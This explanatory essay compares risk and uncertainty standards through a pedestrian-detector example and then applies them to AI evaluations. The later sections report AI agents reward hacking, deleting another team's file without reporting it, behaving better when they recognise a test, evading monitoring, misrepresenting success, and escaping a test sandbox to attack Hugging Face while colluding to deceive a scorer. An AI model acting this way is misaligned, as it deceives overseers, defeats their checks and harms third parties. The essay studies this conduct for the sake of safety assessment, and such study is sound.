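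The current edition of ISO/IEC Guide 51, *Safety aspects* (2014), strengthened the guide's focus on risk reduction. Under the guide, a company can reduce risk without learning anything more about the system. For example, if a self-driving car drives more slowly, a pedestrian it fails to detect is less likely to be hurt, even though nobody has a better estimate of how often it misses pedestrians.

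### Gains and harms

In the ISO 31000 family of standards, risk includes good outcomes. ISO's *Risk management* (ISO 31073, 2022), the vocabulary standard, explains that organisations increasingly use risk management to pursue opportunities as well as deal with threats. Given its test record, the detector has about a 23% chance of missing no more than 100 of the next 10,000 pedestrians. A manufacturer that expected 130 misses could record this possibility as a favourable effect.

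Guide 51 and the definitions that follow it cover only harm. The 2013 entry for *risk* in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, repeats the guide's wording. Hafver, Lera St.Clair and colleagues note in *Uncertainty and climate risk* that the same definition appears in IEC 61508, a standard for safety-critical electronics.

The difference matters when a manufacturer considers delaying a launch to run a larger test. Under ISO 31073, lost sales and injured pedestrians are both effects on objectives, so one assessment can include both. Guide 51 limits the assessment to the injuries, so someone has to weigh the lost sales separately. The ISO 31073 definition doesn't prevent offsetting injuries with sales, though ISO doesn't recommend it. Weighing the two separately makes it harder to hide a rise in injuries behind a commercial gain.

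Hafver and colleagues try to reconcile the two families. They argue that all the common definitions of risk concern uncertain consequences, and that the harm-only definition used by the UN's climate panel can be read as a specialised version of ISO's. They also see ISO's neutrality as an advantage, because an outcome that benefits some people may hurt others. For example, an early launch benefits the manufacturer but exposes pedestrians to risk.

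This works less well for Guide 51, which requires a probability even when a company has no defensible one. The climate panel, by contrast, defines risk as the "potential" for adverse consequences, which doesn't require a number.

### One image and one system

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, ask people who discuss the subject to say which of two problems they mean: whether a system is safe in an open environment that nobody can fully specify, or whether a trained model stays within certain bounds of uncertainty for a given set of inputs. Machine learning measures address only the trained model.

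Their example is an automatic emergency brake. Its software could attach a confidence level to the position and motion of each object around the car, and to whether the object exists at all. An assessor wants to know whether braking always leaves the car in a safe state. If *S* is the set of known safe states and EB is the effect of emergency braking, the requirement is

EB(*S*) ⊆ *S*.

Even if an engineer proves this, the proof covers only the situations that someone included in *S*.

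A network's uncertainty scores can therefore be low when an assessor's uncertainty is high, and vice versa. If every network in an ensemble gives an image a 99% probability of showing a pedestrian, the scores will be close to zero. But an assessor who knows that the manufacturer has changed the camera since the test may still have serious doubts about the system. Conversely, the networks may be evenly split on thousands of blurred images, but an assessor who has counted the errors on such images knows precisely how often the system fails on them.

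A low epistemic score can also result from a wrong assumption that all the networks share. Jiménez and colleagues trained an ensemble on artificial data that followed a curve. The curve bent sharply on the left, where the data had almost no noise, and was smooth on the right, where the data were noisy. Their training method favoured simple functions, so the networks failed to follow the bends on the left. Because they all failed in much the same way, the epistemic score there stayed low. The aleatory score rose because the networks' errors were counted as noise.

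### A limit of 150 misses

Suppose the person who approves the detector will accept at most a 5% chance that it misses more than 150 of the next 10,000 pedestrians. The approval decision then depends on how the assessor treats the test result.

| How the assessor treats the miss rate | Expected misses | Standard deviation | Chance of more than 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1.2% | 120 | 11 | 0.3% |
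| Uncertain, after 12 misses in 1,000 | 130 | 37 | 27% |
| Uncertain, after 120 misses in 10,000 | 121 | 15 | 3% |

An assessor who takes the rate to be exactly 1.2% allows only for chance. The limit is then almost three standard deviations above the expected number of misses, so the detector passes easily. But a test of 1,000 pedestrians can't fix the rate that precisely. An assessor who admits this averages the chance of exceeding the limit over all the plausible rates:

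P(*X* > 150) = ∫ P(*X* > 150 | θ) *p*(θ | test) dθ.

Here *X* is the number of misses, θ is the long-run miss rate, and *p*(θ | test) is the assessor's probability distribution for θ after the test, based on the same uniform prior as before. If θ is 1.2%, the chance of more than 150 misses is 0.3%. It rises to about 48% if θ is 1.5%, and to about 99% if θ is 1.8%. After the test, the probability that θ is above 1.5% is about 26%, and these higher rates account for most of the 27% in the table.

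The alternative prior, which adds half a miss and half a detection to the record, lowers the chance from 27% to about 23%. The detector fails the 5% rule with either prior.

A test ten times as large, with the same share of misses, would bring the chance down to 3%, and the detector would pass. The detector is the same in both tests, but the larger test makes a miss rate as high as 1.5% much less plausible.

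Measurement specialists have a standard tool for such decisions, the guard band. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to checking products against specified requirements, defines it as the gap between the limit on a product's true value and the limit on its measured value. The detector's limit of 150 misses in 10,000 corresponds to 15 in a test of 1,000, but to satisfy the 5% rule it could miss no more than 8. With 9 misses, there would be about a 7% chance that its true miss rate exceeded the limit.

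A strict limit protects pedestrians but can also reject good detectors, a risk that OIML calls the producer's risk. A detector with a true miss rate of 1.2% would fail a test of 1,000 pedestrians about 85% of the time, by missing more than 8. In a test of 10,000, the limit would be about 122 misses, and the same detector would fail about 40% of the time. The manufacturer therefore has its own reason to pay for a larger test. According to OIML, choosing the limits is a business or policy decision that depends on the consequences of poor quality, so statistics can't determine whether 5% is the right threshold.

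OIML's method applies to a property with an essentially unique true value, which fits the long-run miss rate better than the number of future misses. After the larger test, the probability that the rate exceeds 1.5% is about 0.6%, but the probability of more than 150 misses is 3%, because the count is also subject to chance. If the highest acceptable probability is 1%, the detector would therefore meet a requirement on its rate but fail one on its count.

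### Who has to report 27%?

ISO 31073 requires an assessor to take the uncertain rate into account. Its definition includes any missing information that matters to the objectives, and not knowing the rate changes the chance of failure from 0.3% to 27%. The standard doesn't require a calculation, though. ISO 31000 allows organisations to express likelihood in words, so one could write "quite possible" instead of a number.

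An assurance case also can't use the 0.3%, because that figure assumes the miss rate is exactly 1.2%, which a test of 1,000 pedestrians doesn't establish. The case would need the 27%, or another calculation that allows for the limited evidence, such as a bound on the miss rate.

Guide 51 allows an assessor to report 27% but does not require it. An assessor who interprets "probability" as a degree of belief has to average over the possible rates, which gives 27%. An assessor who interprets it as a frequency may instead put the best estimate of the rate into the formula and report 0.3%.

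Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) describe a third practice in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*. Traditional safety assessments don't calculate the uncertainty in their results, so engineers compensate by making deliberately pessimistic assumptions, considering only foreseeable conditions, learning from accidents and analysing the same system in several ways. A pessimistic assessor might use the 95% upper bound on the detector's miss rate, which is 1.9%, and would put the chance of exceeding the limit at more than 99%. Three assessors could therefore report 0.3%, 27% and more than 99% from the same test, all in terms that Guide 51 allows.

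The usual machine learning measures don't produce any of these figures, because they describe single outputs and not totals.

### What the figures leave out

All three figures assume that conditions in use match those in the test. With the day and night miss rates used earlier, if night driving rose from 20% to 29% of encounters, the expected number of misses would rise from 120 to about 150. The chance of exceeding the limit would then be about one half, even if the assessor knew both rates exactly. Hafver and colleagues, like Flage and Aven, recommend checking important assumptions in this way.

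An assurance case has to include such doubts. If the assessor is 80% sure that the streets resemble the test, as in the earlier example, the chance of exceeding the limit is about 22% to 42% after the small test and about 3% to 23% after the large one. A detector that passed the 5% rule on its test record alone might therefore fail once the assessor includes this doubt.

The figures also assume that misses occur independently. If pedestrians walk in pairs, as in the earlier example, the 0.3% rises to about 2.5%.

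A limit on misses per encounter doesn't show how quickly harm might accumulate. Delseny and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000. It would fail 0.06 times an hour in a city with one obstacle a minute, but 0.001 times an hour in countryside with one obstacle an hour. At the same encounter rates, the pedestrian detector, with a miss rate of 1.2%, would miss 0.72 people an hour in the city and 0.012 in the countryside. The limit of 150 also doesn't cover how many of the missed people would be hurt.

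### Metrology's Type A and Type B

Several authors have tried to connect the two kinds of uncertainty in machine learning to those in metrology, the science of measurement. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), an international guide usually called the GUM, defines the uncertainty of a measurement by the spread of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the measured quantity. An evaluation of uncertainty is Type A if it uses statistical analysis of a series of observations, and Type B if it uses anything else, such as earlier experience or general knowledge of the instrument.

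Schiering, Eichstädt and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling of Measuring Systems*, find a "major correspondence", though not a complete one, between Type A and aleatory uncertainty and between Type B and epistemic uncertainty. *Deeply Uncertain* (2020), which compares methods for deep learning, treats Type A and Type B as other names for statistical and systematic uncertainty. It concludes that epistemic uncertainty is always systematic, while aleatory uncertainty can be either. On this view, a smear on a camera lens can cause uncertainty that is aleatory, because the smear corrupts the input, and also systematic, because it does so in every image.

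The GUM rejects the first step of this argument. JCGM states that the two types "are not substitutes for the words 'random' and 'systematic'". The types describe how someone evaluated an uncertainty and imply no difference in its nature. NIST's *Classification of Components of Uncertainty* adds that a random component can become a systematic one when someone uses the result differently. In the detector's test, for example, chance determined which 1,000 pedestrians were included, but any error this caused in the estimate of 1.2% will affect every forecast that uses it.

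The detector's miss rate also shows why the types don't match aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Its standard error, from the 1,000 observations, is about 0.34 percentage points, which is a Type A evaluation. Suppose a traffic expert judges that between 10% and 30% of encounters in use will occur at night, with all values in between equally likely. Given the earlier day and night rates, this adds a standard deviation of about 0.20 points, which is a Type B evaluation. The GUM combines independent components by adding their variances:

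√(0.34² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.40 percentage points.

Both components are epistemic, because each concerns a fixed number that the assessor doesn't know. The number of misses in the next 10,000 encounters will vary by chance, by about 11. That variation is aleatory, but neither component includes it, because the assessor is measuring the miss rate, not predicting a count.

The GUM's Type A and Type B evaluations are closer to the two readings of probability. According to JCGM, Type A uses a distribution derived from observed frequencies, while Type B uses one based on degree of belief. Aven's critics and defenders would recognise that distinction, but the GUM treats the results alike and combines them in one figure.

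Metrologists have also found that the GUM doesn't fully cover machine learning. Its usual method assumes a known measurement model, the formula that links the instrument's readings to the quantity of interest. *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology* (2024) points out that machine learning lacks the physical insight behind such formulas, so the model itself is uncertain. For example, no law of physics links the pixels of an image to the presence of a pedestrian.

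The GUM also does not deal with the uncertainty of labels such as "pedestrian", which are categories and not quantities. Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, propose extending it by giving each possible label a probability. They trace a label's uncertainty to five sources in three groups: the task (inputs that fit more than one label), the measuring system (errors in the training data and errors in the new input), and the modelling approach (the choice of model and the model's parameters). A developer can learn more about what to fix from these groups than from the division into Type A and Type B.

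The gap matters less for the detector's miss rate, which testers estimate by counting. An assessor can use the GUM for the rate while a developer uses a method like Bilson and colleagues' for single images. In both cases, the stated uncertainty will omit any unrecognised systematic effect, as JCGM warns.

### Known events and random failures

Delseny and colleagues, from companies including Airbus, Renault and Thales, compared the vocabularies of machine learning and safety engineering in 2021. They read ISO 31000's definition of risk as covering known events whose occurrence or consequences are uncertain. On this reading, events that nobody has thought of ("unknown unknowns") are uncertain but aren't risks.

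This is narrower than ISO's definition, which doesn't mention events, though a note about how people usually express risk does. An older version of the note, reproduced by the archival research project InterPARES Trust, said that people "often" characterise risk by reference to potential events. The group's reading would exclude an unnoticed failure, such as the one involving people in reflective clothing. ISO's definition can include it, because the manufacturer lacks information that matters to its objective. The manufacturer can leave a safety margin for surprises even though it can't list this failure.

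The group also compared a model's errors to hardware faults. ISO 26262, the standard for electronic faults in road vehicles, treats some hardware failures as random but considers only systematic faults in software. Delseny and colleagues argue that machine learning software has both kinds of error, so its specification should include an acceptable error rate, as a hardware specification does. This would make the detector's 1.2% an explicit requirement. But the comparison would mislead an engineer who wants to add a backup, because two copies of the same trained network, unlike two hardware parts, always fail on the same images.

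The word "risk" also causes confusion, because in machine learning it means a model's average loss over all possible inputs. The group discusses a proposal to bring this meaning closer to the one used in safety by making the loss depend on harm. But you still can't tell from an average how severe the individual harms are. If a needless stop has a loss of 1 and a missed pedestrian a loss of 20, as in the earlier example, then 100 needless stops and 5 missed pedestrians have the same total loss. Safety standards assess severity separately, partly because few people would regard those outcomes as equivalent.

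The group considered a formula linking a model's error on its training data to its error in use, but it was impractical. For a network with a complexity of 100,000 on the formula's scale, keeping the possible gap between the two errors to about 0.00001 would require around 10¹⁵ training examples. A separate test like the detector's avoids this problem because the assessor can count errors on images not used in training.

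### Severe uncertainty

In *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati distinguish what people can meaningfully quantify from what they can't. In their account, risk concerns unwanted events and usually involves probabilities, which may be imprecise. Under "severe uncertainty", people may be able to list the possible outcomes but have no meaningful probabilities for them.

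Zanotti and colleagues' main example is general-purpose AI, such as large language models. Developers can foresee that someone will try to make a model write malicious software, but Zanotti and colleagues doubt that anyone could give this a probability before many people are using the model. It is also hard to predict who will be affected, because people can adapt such a model to tasks its developers never planned.

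This line doesn't match the one between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty can be quantified. Most of the uncertainty behind the 27% is epistemic, and the assessor calculated it from a test record. *Deeply Uncertain* notes that fields such as decision analysis call aleatory uncertainty "risk" and epistemic uncertainty simply "uncertainty", so anyone who combined the two vocabularies might wrongly conclude that epistemic uncertainty can't be quantified.

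The account also conflicts with ISO 31073, which doesn't require anyone to quantify uncertainty before calling it a source of risk. An organisation that follows that standard already treats as part of risk what Zanotti and colleagues want to add to discussions of AI risk. Their argument has more force against Guide 51 and the EU AI Act, which define risk in terms of probability.

Analysts who use knowledge-based probabilities would question this distinction. They hold that an assessor can give any event a probability, including the misuse of a language model, but that the knowledge behind it may be weak. The disagreement is partly about what makes a probability "meaningful". The practical result for a decision-maker is similar, because a rule such as "no more than a 5% chance" gives little protection if the 5% is close to a guess.

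Decision-makers can still act without a reliable probability. Zanotti and colleagues divide risk, as disaster planners do, into the hazard, the people and property exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. For the detector, the hazard is a moving car that fails to detect someone. The manufacturer can lower the car's speed, choose streets where few people walk, and avoid routes past nursing homes, where a collision would be more likely to kill. Each measure would reduce the danger whether the true miss rate is 1.2% or 4%. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because its developers often don't know who is exposed.

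## How do published assessments of AI systems report uncertainty?

Many published tests of AI systems give their result as a single number. If the pedestrian detector's manufacturer reported only a miss rate of 1.2%, readers would not learn that the 95% confidence interval from a test of 1,000 pedestrians is about 0.6% to 2.1%, or that conditions on the streets might differ from those in the test. A review of research on hiring software counted how often studies omit such information. Published tests of general-purpose models omit more of it, because their scores depend on more factors that could have varied.

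### Fairness tests of hiring tools

Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, examined whether academic studies of fairness in hiring tools follow the principles of risk analysis. They took the studies from an earlier survey by Fabris and colleagues, which had identified 21 fairness metrics in 22 studies. (The 2026 paper's abstract refers to 22 metrics, but its table lists 21.)

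Wilson and colleagues first checked whether each metric is itself a probability, which requires values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1 across all possible outcomes. Only one metric qualified, a measure of how well a program can infer a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from the other data a hiring tool uses. They classified the other 20 as measures of severity. For example, the difference between two groups' selection rates measures how unequal an outcome is, but not how likely it is.

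Researchers can report the uncertainty of a metric even if it isn't a probability. For example, they can calculate a confidence interval for a difference in selection rates just as they can for a miss rate. But of 28 sets of results, 21 (75%) had no estimate of variability. Four sets had one for every result, and three had one for some results. In their initial review of the studies, Wilson and colleagues found none that formally described epistemic uncertainty.

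### Résumé screening, analysed again

To show what a fuller assessment might look like, Wilson and colleagues returned to data that two of them had published in 2024. In that study, three language models ranked résumés for real job descriptions in nine occupations. The researchers added names suggesting Black or white men or women, so that equally qualified candidates differed only in apparent race and gender. The 2024 paper reported that one model, GritLM, gave white names an advantage of about 10% among the top tenth of candidates for accounting jobs, a figure given without its uncertainty. It also reported that white names had a statistically significant advantage in 85.1% of tests, which does not show how large the disparities were.

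The new analysis measured disparate impact, the lowest selection rate of any group divided by the highest. Under a legal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as discriminatory. When GritLM chose the top 50 candidates, the ratio between Black and white men averaged 0.763. Wilson and colleagues resampled the data 5,000 times and got a 95% confidence interval of 0.759 to 0.768 for that average. The ratio was below 0.8 in 55.4% of screenings, with an interval of 54.1% to 56.7%.

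These narrow intervals measure uncertainty about an average, which is epistemic, but Wilson and colleagues treat them as evidence of little stochastic (aleatory) uncertainty. The aleatory part is the variation between individual screenings, which is very large, with ratios ranging from 0.042 to 1. An employer filling one vacancy could get almost any result in that range, however precisely the researchers know the average.

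They then replaced the 0.8 threshold with 0.666, which corresponds to selecting 20 people from one group and 30 from the other, the smallest disparity they calculated would be statistically significant. The share of screenings classed as discriminatory fell from 55.4% to 20.7%. They treated the choice of threshold as epistemic uncertainty and combined the two results into an interval probability of harm, from 19.67% to 56.70%.

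That interval mixes answers to two different questions. Testing more résumés would not show which threshold is right, because that depends on what people decide to count as discrimination. Under IEC 31010, this would be linguistic or decision uncertainty. The comparison is still useful because it shows that changing the threshold moves the result by about 35 percentage points, while the sampling error is little more than one point. Reporting only a confidence interval would have left out the larger uncertainty.

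Wilson and colleagues propose an "AI Risk Report Card" with six entries: the activity, its possible consequence, the severity, the stochastic uncertainty, the epistemic uncertainty and an overall level of risk. The assessor grades the strength of knowledge rather than putting a number on the epistemic uncertainty. For résumé screening with GritLM, the card lists moderate harm, minimal stochastic uncertainty, high epistemic uncertainty and an overall grade of "very high risk". The epistemic uncertainty is high partly because the experiment left out human reviewers and used artificial variations in the résumés. Because greater epistemic uncertainty raises the overall grade, an employer could lower it through research alone, without making the software fairer. Nobody has yet tested whether the card helps people make decisions.

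### What makes a test score vary

Unlike the pedestrian detector, a general-purpose language model may succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, because its output is sampled. Its behaviour also depends on the instructions and tools that the testers choose.

| Source of variation | How evaluators usually treat it | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes between runs of one task | Aleatory | Average over more runs |
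| Other tasks would give other results | Aleatory, if the tasks count as a random sample | Add tasks |
| Other prompts or tools would change the behaviour | Epistemic, though many tests hold them fixed | Vary the prompts and tools |
| Whoever marks the runs makes mistakes | Epistemic | Compare the marks with known cases |
| Conditions in use differ from the test | Epistemic | Observe the model in use |

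Standard statistics covers the first two rows. If a test has *k* tasks and *n* independent runs of each, then

Var(average score) = *B*/*k* + *W*/(*kn*).

Here *B* is the variance between the tasks' long-run rates, and *W* is the average variance between runs of the same task. Running each task more times shrinks only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

### Twenty-five scenarios

In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent cheats to complete a task. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents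 Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1% each.

According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times. With one variant per scenario, that would be 125 runs per model. The actual design must be more complicated, because 4.1% of 125 isn't a whole number, but 125 runs give an idea of the scale. A score of 0.8% would then mean cheating in one run, and 4.1% in about five. If two models had the same underlying rate of cheating, chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as one to five about a fifth of the time.

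More runs could settle that comparison. If the rates held over 1,250 runs per model, one model would cheat in about 10 runs and the other in about 51, which would leave almost no doubt about which cheats more in these 25 scenarios. The small number of runs matters even more when forecasting how often a model will cheat over many more runs. With the same uniform prior as for the detector, one run with cheating in 125 gives a forecast of about 157 in the next 10,000 runs, with a standard deviation of about 111. The alternative prior lowers the forecast to about 119, and simply multiplying the score by 10,000 gives 80.

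How much the extra runs would reveal about other scenarios depends on how the cheating is spread across scenarios. Suppose a model scores 4%. It may cheat in 4% of runs in every scenario. The standard error after 125 runs would then be about 1.8 percentage points, and ten times as many runs would cut it to about 0.6. Or it may always cheat in one scenario and never in the other 24. Repeating the same scenarios would then give 4% every time. But if the model cheats in 4% of all such scenarios, it would have a 36% chance of scoring 0% on a new set of 25 and a 26% chance of scoring 8% or more.

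Some evidence suggests that cheating is concentrated in this way. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports early results from a different set of test environments. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on average, but it cheated in a substantial number of runs in only two environments. Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs. The two models had tied in Gray Swan's scenarios, but their cheating rates differed widely in these environments. The post describes a few days' work and calls its findings very tentative, but more runs of Gray Swan's 25 scenarios could not have revealed this difference.

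Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 but doesn't explain how Gray Swan calculated it. Random variation between 125 independent runs would alone produce a 95% interval of about that width. If the interval covers only that variation, it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

Even an interval that included differences between the scenarios would depend on treating them as a random sample. Gray Swan's researchers write their own benchmarks and have no list of all possible scenarios from which to draw 25 at random. The term *B*/*k* therefore describes an imagined population, and Aven objects to long-run rates for the same reason. Someone who wants to know how often an agent will cheat at a particular company would learn more from a few scenarios based on that company's work than from another thousand runs of the existing ones.

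### Prompts and marking

The wording of a prompt can affect measured results more than chance does. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) of the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary prompt to 8.5% under the strictest one, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating would mean failure. With 506 runs per prompt, chance variation between runs could explain only a few percentage points of that drop. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest prompt.

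Kouremetis's study design is better at measuring a prompt's average effect across models than its effect on any one model. Each model attempted each task once under each prompt, so the results don't show how much a model's behavior varies between attempts at the same task. Kouremetis reports that four models cheated more when told not to, but with 23 runs per model and prompt, some of those increases could be due to chance.

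Marking is another source of error. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the cybersecurity tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. An evaluator who didn't check for cheating would have overstated their success rate by about 15 percentage points, and a larger test marked the same way would have had the same error.

Checks for cheating by AI systems can also fail. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK government's AI Security Institute used a language model to search test records for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. NIST had people confirm each successful case of cheating it reported, but warns that its figures show what its current tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

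False alarms matter most when cheating is rare. If a monitor wrongly flagged one honest run in 125, a model that never cheated would appear to cheat in 0.8% of runs. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in tasks so that a program, rather than a human or AI judge, can detect when an agent uses them. This makes the count more reliable for the planted shortcuts, though an agent might still find one that nobody planted.

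### When a model recognises the test

Unlike the pedestrian detector, a language model may be able to behave better because it is being tested. In one environment with an obvious temptation to cheat, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 also recognises tests without being told, its scores may understate how often it will cheat in use, and more runs of those tests would make the estimate more precise without correcting that bias.

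Developers have begun to measure evaluation awareness. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a concrete choice it made, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the model would have behaved without this awareness. Without such an estimate, an assessor knows that the test results may be biased but not by how much or in which direction.

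Studying models in real use avoids part of this problem. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, covers 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring occurred in about 2% of sessions, as did severe cases of misrepresenting success. With a sample this large, the standard error of each rate is only about 0.15 percentage points. But the sessions came from one public dataset and Transluce's own work, so the rates could differ elsewhere. The rates also aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's, because the tasks and the definitions of misconduct differ.

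Some developers sum up such evidence in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that the company's models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four supporting claims, based on evidence such as earlier models and the company's alignment tests, use only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". A firmer overall conclusion is reasonable if the supporting evidence is at least partly independent. But several of the supporting claims could be wrong together if models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which the report lists as a limitation.

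### From test scores to harm

Neither a cheating rate nor a miss rate measures risk on its own. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that measures of what an AI model can do should be inputs to a risk model, not its result.

Touzet and colleagues consider the uncertainty about advanced AI largely epistemic. Developers have little historical data, analysis of AI risks has large gaps, and outside researchers often can't examine a model's weights. Even developers don't fully understand how their models work, because training fits billions or trillions of numbers to data instead of assembling parts that people designed. Laboratory tests are also unlikely to establish how a model will behave in other settings, with users or alongside other AI systems. Touzet and colleagues expect this uncertainty to last as long as developers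 build AI this way.

The effects of prompts and test awareness support their view for questions such as how many companies AI agents will harm next year. But whether an agent known to cheat in 4% of runs will cheat in its next run is still mostly a matter of chance.

Touzet and colleagues adopt Guide 51's definition of risk instead of ISO 31000's because many experts disagree with counting good outcomes as risk, and because ISO 31000 is more concerned with risks to an organisation than to society. Both are good reasons for a safety assessment to focus on harm. But Guide 51 doesn't define uncertainty, while the ISO 31000 family defines it as missing knowledge, which they think dominates in AI. They fill the gap by asking modellers to report uncertainty explicitly.

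### Scenario models

The proposed models have two connected parts. The first is a set of scenarios that trace each step from a hazard to a harm. Engineers already have fault trees and event trees for this. A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to the failures that could combine to cause it. An event tree starts with one event and follows what could happen next, as in the gas plant's sequence from leak to explosion. The second part estimates the probability of each step and the severity of the outcome, using data where available and structured expert judgement otherwise.

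Suppose a coding agent evades monitoring in 2% of sessions, human reviewers miss between 5% and 50% of these cases, and between 0.1% and 5% of the missed cases cause serious harm. Multiplying the lowest and then the highest values gives a probability of serious harm per session between

2% × 5% × 0.1% = 1 in 1,000,000

and

2% × 50% × 5% = 1 in 2,000.

Only the first step has a precise figure, and measuring it better would hardly narrow this 500-fold range. A study of how often reviewers miss such cases would narrow it much more. Without a scenario, an evaluator might keep refining the estimate of the cheating rate because it is the easiest part to measure.

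Steps can also depend on one another, like the misses of the car's two detectors. Touzet and colleagues find that published estimates of AI risk tend to leave out this dependence. They recommend methods that represent it, such as Bayesian networks, which give the probability of each event for every combination of outcomes of the events that influence it. They also want developers to update the models after new tests and incidents.

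Touzet and colleagues suggest one arrangement in which developers would build the risk models, independent experts would audit them, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They distinguish risk modeling from a safety case, which doesn't aim to map every route to harm or estimate its probability. The results of a risk model could serve as evidence in a safety case.

### Events with no record

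Test results are difficult to compare with a risk limit when the harm has never happened. If an event has a probability *p* in each independent trial, the probability of seeing none in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound on *p* of about 3/*n*. A million sessions without a catastrophe would therefore be compatible with a rate of three per million. To show that the rate is below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion such sessions with the same system under the same conditions, and developers usually release a new model long before reaching that number.

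Dividing a catastrophe into steps makes better use of the evidence. Faisal recounts that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. One such attack is too little evidence for a good estimate of how often they happen. But evaluators don't have to wait for another attack to measure separately how often agents cheat, whether they can leave a test environment and whether they cooperate in doing so.

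Some steps will still have no record, so experts will have to estimate the numbers. Touzet and colleagues recommend checking how well calibrated those experts are. An evaluator can do this by asking them questions with known answers, but an expert who does well on those questions may still misjudge a kind of event that has never occurred.

The final figure can also depend on how an analyst handles ignorance. In the coding example, using the midpoint of each range gives a probability of serious harm of about 1 in 7,100. Using the geometric mean, which many analysts prefer for ranges that span several powers of ten, gives about 1 in 45,000. If the limit were 1 in 10,000, the agent would fail with the first method and pass with the second on the same evidence. A regulator could rely on the comparison if the whole range fell on one side of the limit. Otherwise, the model is more useful for deciding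 which step to study or where to add a safeguard.

Touzet and colleagues accept that some risks can't feasibly be quantified and need verbal ratings or scores instead. They also don't want safety to depend on probabilities alone. The five fields they compared (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations) combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic requirements, which a system must meet however unlikely the accident. Touzet and colleagues want similar guarantees against the worst harms from AI, and they call for research into systems that can be proven safe because current models are too opaque for developers to provide strong guarantees.
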